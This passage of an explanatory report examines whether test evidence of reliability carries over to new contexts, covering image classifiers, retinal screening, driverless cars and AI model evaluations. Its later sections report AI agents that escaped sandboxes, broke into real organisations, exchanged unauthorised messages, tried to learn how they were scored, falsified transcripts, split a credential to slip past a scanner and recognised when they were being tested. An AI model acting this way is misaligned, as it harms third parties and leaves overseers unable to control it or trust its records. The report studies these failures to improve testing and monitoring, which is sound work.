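The differences between copies are small, however, compared with the accuracy they all lost. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average. ObjectNet lowered it by about 50, and the copies barely differed on that test. The ObjectNet comparison is rough because that dataset covers only some of the ImageNet classes. For an owner who moves such a network to a new context, weaknesses common to every copy are a greater risk than an unlucky seed.

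The table also contains evidence of successful transfer. BiT was 10 points better than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, 26 points better on ObjectNet, and better on every other row. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger networks trained on more data improved roughly in step on familiar and unfamiliar images. So the old record helps somewhat in choosing between different kinds of network, though it hardly helps in choosing between copies of one kind. This regularity is the sort of principle that premise 3 requires, but it predicts average accuracy and does not put a limit on failures.

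Testers can also measure the strength of distortions such as blur, so they can increase it in steps and record how accuracy changes. Where accuracy falls steadily, blur is a stress factor like the load on a lever. Engineers can seldom test ordinary software this way. But this method works only for differences that somebody has thought of and can imitate, and photographs from a new clinic may differ in ways that nobody has measured.

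### An eye clinic with a different camera

D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a system that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. One of its main purposes is to help clinics with too few doctors. Its developers trained it on photographs from the United States and from eye hospitals in India. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 photographs like those used in training, and on 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data.

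They measured how often each copy gave a patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. The ten copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera test was smaller, which increases variation, but after allowing for this, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 7 times in 1,000.

For each of the four familiar cameras, a given score meant nearly the same actual risk of disease whichever of two copies produced it, so tests on those cameras would not have distinguished the two. For the new camera, the same score meant different risks depending on the copy. A clinic with the new camera that refers everyone above a fixed score could therefore send too many patients to a specialist, or too few, depending on which copy it received.

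The experiment involved only one new type of camera. It shows that the copies diverged but does not show that the system became worse on average. The evidence from a second system, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies across four skin types and found variation beyond chance for one skin type (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time. They describe this analysis as exploratory.

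They conclude that developers should test medical systems in the clinics and on the patients they are meant for. This often takes fewer test cases than one might expect, because learned systems tend to make errors much more often than a reactor's protection system does. If a network is wrong about 10% of patients, a sample of about 380 patients with known diagnoses is enough to estimate its error rate to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. A clinic that can collect such a sample has little need to infer the network's reliability from its record at another clinic.

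The miss rate is harder to measure for rare diseases. If 1 patient in 100 has the disease, those 380 patients will include about four with it, far too few to show how often the network misses it. Measuring a 10% miss rate to the same precision would take about 38,000 patients, unless the clinic can find extra confirmed cases.

### Moving a driverless car to another city

Driverless cars combine learned components with a very demanding safety target. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers were that year.

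Strong evidence from elsewhere reduces the distance. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million. (These figures come from conservative Bayesian inference.)

A fleet of three thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would reach 275 million miles in less than two years. But the 275-million-mile figure applies to an unchanging car in statistically unchanging conditions, and Zhao and colleagues note that developers keep updating their cars during testing. Moving to a new city also changes the conditions.

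The human figure also depends on driving conditions, so a comparison is fair only if human and machine drivers face the same roads. The made-up rates below show how a comparison can mislead when the roads differ.

| Crashes per million miles | Highways | City streets |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2 | 6 |
| Driverless car | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a self-driving car has 3 crashes per million miles on highways and 8 on other roads, while human drivers have 2 and 6. The car is worse on both kinds of road. But if it does 90% of its miles on highways and people do only half of theirs there, the car averages 3.5 crashes per million miles and people average 4, so the car looks safer overall. In a new city where only 20% of miles are on highways, the car would average 7 and human drivers 5.2. Separating the road types would expose this mistake, but the same thing can happen with weather, time of day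 or anything else the comparison leaves out.

Another problem is that a long failure-free record may include few examples of a situation that is common in the new context. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Imagine a car that works mostly at night and meets such a bus only once every million miles. After 10 million miles, it has stopped correctly all ten times. At 95% confidence, ten successes are compatible with a car that fails to stop about a quarter of the time. If its owner moves it to a city where it drives at school times and meets a stopped bus every 10,000 miles, it could drive past one about every 39,000 miles. Millions more miles at night would do little to rule this out, because they would include only a few stopped buses. A few hundred staged encounters would rule it out if the car stopped every time.

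Evidence of reliability should transfer better for some parts of a driverless car than for others. Zhao and colleagues describe safety systems that contain no learned components and have a simple task, such as stopping the car when something goes wrong. Engineers can check these systems by conventional methods, as they would a hardware interlock. But the emergencies these systems handle depend on how the learned part behaves, so a new city can place different demands on the safety systems even if nobody changes them.

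### Measuring whether the tests resemble the new city

Developers also test driverless cars on collections of *scenarios*, which are descriptions of driving situations. A good result is better evidence of how the car will perform in a city if the collection resembles what the car will meet there. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this resemblance.

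They sort situations by five features: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and low or high speed. This gives 32 categories. If $\pi_k$ is the share of test scenarios in category $k$ and $\theta_k$ is its share of real driving, the distance between the two is

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{32} |\pi_k - \theta_k|$$

A distance of 0 means the shares match exactly, and 1 means the two have nothing in common. Since nobody knows the real shares precisely, the method estimates them from limited observations, allows for a range of prior beliefs, and gives the distance as an interval.

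The paper's numerical example uses 1,600 artificial scenarios and gives a distance between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which the paper presents as very good agreement. Such a small distance is surprising because extra difficult scenarios were deliberately included. By the paper's own figures, adverse weather makes up 30% of expected driving but about 38% of the test scenarios, so the distance between the two must be at least 0.08. The result could be so much smaller only if the road observations had nearly the same proportions as the test scenarios. The paper describes no separate set of observations and seems to have used the scenarios' own counts instead. The example therefore explains the method but does not show how it performs on a real city.

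If, within each category, the car is as likely to fail in the city as in the tests, then moving from the test scenarios to the city can raise its overall failure probability by at most $D_{\text{TV}}$. Even a distance of 0.0045 is too large to support a target of 1 failure in 10,000 scenarios, because it is 45 times that target.

The assumption about categories is also strong. None of the 32 mentions school buses, trams or local road markings, so the distance could be zero for a city full of things the car has never encountered. More categories would help, but each would need enough observations to estimate its share. The paper also acknowledges that the test scenarios and the picture of the city often come from the same limited data, so both may omit the same things.

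Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. They want to use the measure to support the belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old. A distance alone cannot support this belief. It has no direction, so it is the same whether rain becomes more or less common, and it does not show which kinds of weather make the car fail.

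## What tests of AI models and agents support in deployment

A *general-purpose* AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, does whatever job its user describes, so its context can change with every request. A driverless car's surroundings also change, but its job stays the same. Developers increasingly run general-purpose models as *agents*, which use software tools to carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. They test a model before releasing it, but almost everything around the model can be different when it is later used.

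| What changes | In a typical test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Testers, or a fixed list of questions | Anyone, including people who want to misuse the model |
| Prompts | Short and self-contained | Untidy, and often part of a long conversation |
| Tools | Simulated or restricted | Live websites, files and accounts |
| Permissions | Those the tester grants | Those each customer grants |
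| Length of task | Minutes or hours | Up to days or weeks |
| Other agents | None, or a known set | Unknown agents using the same systems |
| Safeguards | Sometimes switched off | Usually switched on |
| Model version | A version from before release | Later versions |

Some of these differences make deployment safer than testing. Developers often turn off safeguards to measure what a model can do by itself, so a test may produce more failures than ordinary use would.

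Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can succeed on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the model fails on input $x$. The failure probability is then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

For a program that always does the same thing on the same input, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and this becomes the earlier formula for the probability of failure on demand. The density-ratio bound still holds for a model that behaves randomly, provided $f(x)$ is the same in both contexts. A new version of the model changes $f(x)$, and a new tool or safeguard may change it too.

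### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on exactly the mix of tasks it will be given in use, and sees no failures. At 99% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.00046. If customers then run the model a million times a day, it could fail up to 460 times a day even though the context hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior beliefs would give the model about a 1% chance of completing its first day without a failure. To support a claim of at most one failure a day at the same confidence, the developer would need 4.6 million runs without a failure.

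A developer can learn more from the same number of queries by measuring $f(x)$, the chance that a given query produces a particular unwanted behaviour, for each one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found that the largest value in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

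Suppose 1 query in 1,000 has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the rest have none. If a tester asks 10,000 queries once each, there is about a 90% chance that no dangerous answer appears. With a million queries a day in deployment, the model would produce about ten dangerous answers daily. But the tester's 10,000 queries probably include about ten of the risky ones, and measuring each query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing a dangerous answer) would reveal them.

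A high elicitation probability is a warning before any failure occurs, as damaged O-rings were on a shuttle that landed safely, so in this respect a language model is easier to assess than an ordinary program. The forecast covers more queries than the test did, but it still depends on the new queries being similar to the tested ones.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour and could therefore weaken a test record. Suppose 90% of real requests look like real use to the model, but only 2% of test prompts do. Requests that look real are then 45 times as common in deployment as in the tests (a density ratio of 45). Only about 200 of the 10,000 clean runs involve such requests, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.00046 to about 0.02.

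If the model can distinguish every test from every real request, all of deployment counts as new input and the bound is 1, however closely the testers matched the topics that users ask about. The model might still behave equally well in both contexts, but the tests could not show that it does.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction inside six models that anyone can download. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, which each layer transforms in turn. Heidari and colleagues compared these numbers for 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair presented the reader as a real user, and the other presented the reader as an AI evaluator. The average difference gave a scale from "real use" to "test". They scored 100 real conversations and 100 questions from a test of honesty on this scale, and repeated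 this with ten different samples.

In every model, at least one layer correctly ranked a random pair of prompts, one real and one from the test, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the honesty questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so the scale may partly measure those differences.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to the honesty questions and had another model judge whether each answer showed any awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The internal scores also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test, and for four of the six models the correlation was no stronger than for a scale chosen at random. Either the models distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it, or the scale measures something else. The second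 explanation is probably incomplete, because shifting the internal numbers towards "test" made several models mention tests more often. A tester therefore cannot rule out evaluation awareness just by reading a model's answers.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open models judge whether each of 500 conversations, from a 2025 dataset by Needham and colleagues, was a test or real use. Twenty-four models did better than chance. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the best model ranked the test as more likely to be a test 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people.

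Much of this ability came from recognizing format. In another experiment, some tests were worded casually and some real requests were laid out like a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions. The best model's score fell to 62%, and two models that had scored 68% and 64% dropped to about chance.

Nayan and colleagues tested whether such cues affect safety by giving 35 models harmful requests with different statements attached and measuring how often the models complied.

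| Statement added to the request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

On average, the models complied less often when the prompt described the situation as real than when it included no statement about reality or grading, so the plain benchmark made them look less safe. Statements about grading had nearly the same effect as statements about reality. These averages do not support the warning from Nayan and colleagues that benchmark scores become "optimistic upper bounds" on safety.

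Models reacted very differently. Calling a request hypothetical made one model comply 30 percentage points more often, while mentioning reality or a grader made another comply 44 points less often. Only 21 of the 140 effects were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the other 119 were zero. The experiment had about 113 responses for each model and statement, too few to reliably detect a change of a few points.

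A sentence claiming that a situation is real is also a poor substitute for real use, since a tester can write one too. Experiments that use such sentences can measure how behaviour changes between two kinds of test, but comparing a test with deployment requires observing deployment.

Both studies used models with at most 49 billion parameters, and the most capable models may be better at recognising tests. According to Heidari and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, as a key development of the past year. They also describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

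The effect of testing on behavior varies in size and direction from model to model. The evidence therefore does not justify assuming that every model behaves worse when nobody is testing it, and it does not provide a standard correction for test results.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, two AI developers found that models they were testing had broken into the computers of real organisations. Both developers had relied on the test environment being isolated from the internet.

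Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the environment. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a model gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all.

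These models treated real systems as part of a test, which is the opposite of the usual problem with evaluation awareness. One recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Another noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026. A third, the most recent, eventually stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

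This complicates the obvious remedy for evaluation awareness, which is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity tests commonly contain realistic details, so realism alone does not give a model clear evidence that a target is real. Making tests more realistic therefore makes it harder for a model to distinguish real targets from simulated ones.

The problem lay in the models' behaviour as well as in their isolation. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that one of the same models took unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

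Testers can also easily miss rare failures. Before these incidents, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts after the tests. A random sample of 10,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had a 64% chance of including none of the six failures. Four of the six came from the same exercise, so the failures were not independent.

OpenAI's case involved many more agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but all of them could use an internal service for installing software. They found ways to exchange messages through this service and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

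METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Its main finding about the motive was that the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts, and METR says these tools are often unreliable.

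Several assumptions behind the tests were wrong besides the one about internet access:

- **Independence.** Runs that share discoveries are not separate trials. An assessor who counted 1,200 agents as 1,200 independent results would have greatly overstated the evidence.
- **Solvable tasks.** Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by the intended method. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.
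- **Accurate records.** METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A tester who relies on such transcripts could miss failures.

The isolated environment, or *sandbox*, was also a digital system in a new context. OpenAI had tested and validated it, but more persistent models sent it inputs that earlier models had not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar change in a different test. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but a new model designed for very long tasks spent an hour finding a way out so that it could publish its results on a public website. The earlier models' failure to escape had been evidence about those models as well as about the sandbox.

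These incidents do not show how often AI products fail in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The models in both companies' tests also ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI later found that adding its public chatbot's standing instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these tasks. A failure rate therefore describes a model combined with its instructions, tools and safeguards, just as the Therac-20's record reflected both its software and its interlocks.

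### Building a case for deployment

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that engineers use to set out why they think a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses such cases for the most capable AI models, which it calls safety cases, and also defines them in terms of deployment in a given context.

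*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes stricter rules for these arguments. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should logically imply the larger one, and any extra assumption should be stated as a claim that needs its own evidence. For example, "the model passed its tests, so it will be safe in use" is valid only with the added claim that the tests represent the intended use. Engineers should also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a step. One defeater is the possibility that the model recognised the tests, which weakens the link between the evidence and the claim. Another is a failure in actual use, which contradicts the claim directly.

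To judge the strength of evidence for a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Let $a$ be the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ the chance if it is false. One measure they describe is

$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

This ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means the evidence is weak.

Suppose a model that is safe in deployment has a 95% chance of passing the tests and an unsafe one has a 5% chance. As evidence that a model is safe, a pass then scores 0.9, the difference between the two chances. If the unsafe model can recognise tests and behave well during them, it may also have a 95% chance of passing, which would reduce the score to 0. A longer test does not help if both models would still pass equally often.

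Bloomfield and Rushby give a related example about changes to a system. A team wants to show that its method for judging test results is sound, and its evidence is that the method worked on the system's previous version. If the requirements have changed since then, this evidence says nothing about the new requirements, unless the team knows more about how the old and new ones are related. They conclude that it is then worth nothing, even though it looked strong at first. (They recommend using such measures informally, without actual numbers in most cases.)

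*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope". It requires fresh checks at regular intervals or after particular events, because both the AI and its surroundings can change. This approach works well for a model with one job, but the scope of a general-purpose model is harder to define. If the company selling the model defines the scope as anything a customer might ask, its tests can cover only a tiny part of it. A narrower scope is easier to support with evidence, but something then has to prevent or detect use outside it.

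Part of the context is also hard to write down. Shaw points out that whether software suits its purpose often depends on knowledge that people never record, such as a client's unspoken expectations or an expert's sense of when something is wrong. Tests based on a written specification will omit this knowledge. Shaw also argues that generative AI permits only probabilistic assurances because it is built on statistics, not logic. Failure rates for ordinary software were always probabilistic too, but with generative AI developers lose the alternative of a proof that covers every input.

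Shaw proposes keeping a list of "credentials" for each system. Each entry records a property, its value, how credible that value is, and where it came from. An entry for the 10,000 clean runs might give a failure rate of at most 0.00046, at 99% confidence, from tests before release. This format would help people combine different kinds of evidence, but it has no separate field for context. Whoever writes the entry would have to record the users, tools and safeguards along with the source. Otherwise, a customer could easily read the failure rate as a property of the model alone.

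### Learning from real use

Developers can make tests more relevant by building them from real use. After its long-running model got around restrictions, OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. OpenAI says that tests should match the mix and length of tasks in deployment, and that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of a model's actions. In one case, the model had split a password-like credential into two pieces to get it past a scanner, which checking each action separately could have missed.

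Tests built from past failures mainly cover problems somebody has already noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything and that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. It therefore recommends starting with a limited release that is closely monitored and can be paused or reversed.

In this account, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it established that its agents had caused the Hugging Face intrusion. The two findings are consistent because the good record came from internal use with the new safeguards, while the intrusion came from tests that ran without the company's usual monitoring.

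OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because in its investigation OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors. A monitor can also miss new kinds of failure, so its success rate needs testing under each new set of conditions.

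People also have to act on what they find. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that finding was. They had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

Some of the companies' new rules require testers to check assumptions about context. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment makes the description false.

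A change of model also requires new evidence. Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, and the newest reacted best. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from this because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Even if newer models tend to behave better, the next one would still need testing. A company that replaces its model every few months may never build a long record for any one version.

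### Whether broad training makes a record more portable

A defender of general-purpose models could object that comparing them with ordinary software is unfair. A payroll program contains only the rules its programmers wrote for payroll, while a language model learns from a wide variety of texts and tasks, and developers test it on many kinds of work. If it follows instructions in thousands of different tasks, it has probably learned something general about following instructions that it can use in untested tasks.

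For average performance on everyday tasks, a broadly trained model's record probably carries over to new contexts better than a payroll program's would. Some evidence supports this. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, the image network with much broader training kept more of its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. OpenAI found that its models followed instructions less well as tasks grew longer, but that training one to remember instructions kept its behaviour acceptable for longer.

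But unwanted behavior can also carry over from one task to another. OpenAI believes that its agents began communicating without permission because other training had taught models to work together. Anthropic noticed one of its models writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, apparently because some of its training tasks had one.

Anthropic also tested this deliberately by training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating, then placing it in simulated scenarios. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other systems, and to satisfy a grader, it was willing to give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity scenarios. This is good evidence that habits learned in one kind of task can affect behavior in very different ones.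 Because the evidence came from simulations, it does not show how often this would happen in real use.

Broad generalisation could still help an assessor, because a failure in one task would be a warning about others. To use successes in the same way, the assessor has to count contexts as well as runs. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, with 200 runs in each of 50 settings. If those settings are a random sample of the ones in which customers will use the model, the assessor can be 99% confident that it nearly always fails in at most about 9% of customers' settings. That limit would be about 0.046% if each of the 10,000 runs had used a different randomly chosen setting, but the tests covered only 50. Testing in more settings would therefore help more than adding runs in the same ones.

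Testing a model in more varied settings may still not show how it behaves in real use. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave one way in every test, however much the tests differ, and another way in deployment. Developers can observe real use only in deployment, so a limited release with monitoring provides evidence that a larger benchmark does not.

Developers could find out how well their test results carry over to deployment by publishing a predicted failure rate before each release and the observed rate afterwards, counting failures the same way both times. Across many releases, this would show whether models with better test results also fail less often in use, and how far off the predictions tend to be. OpenAI's report that better results on its new tests led to safer behaviour is a step in this direction, but it gives no figures for either.
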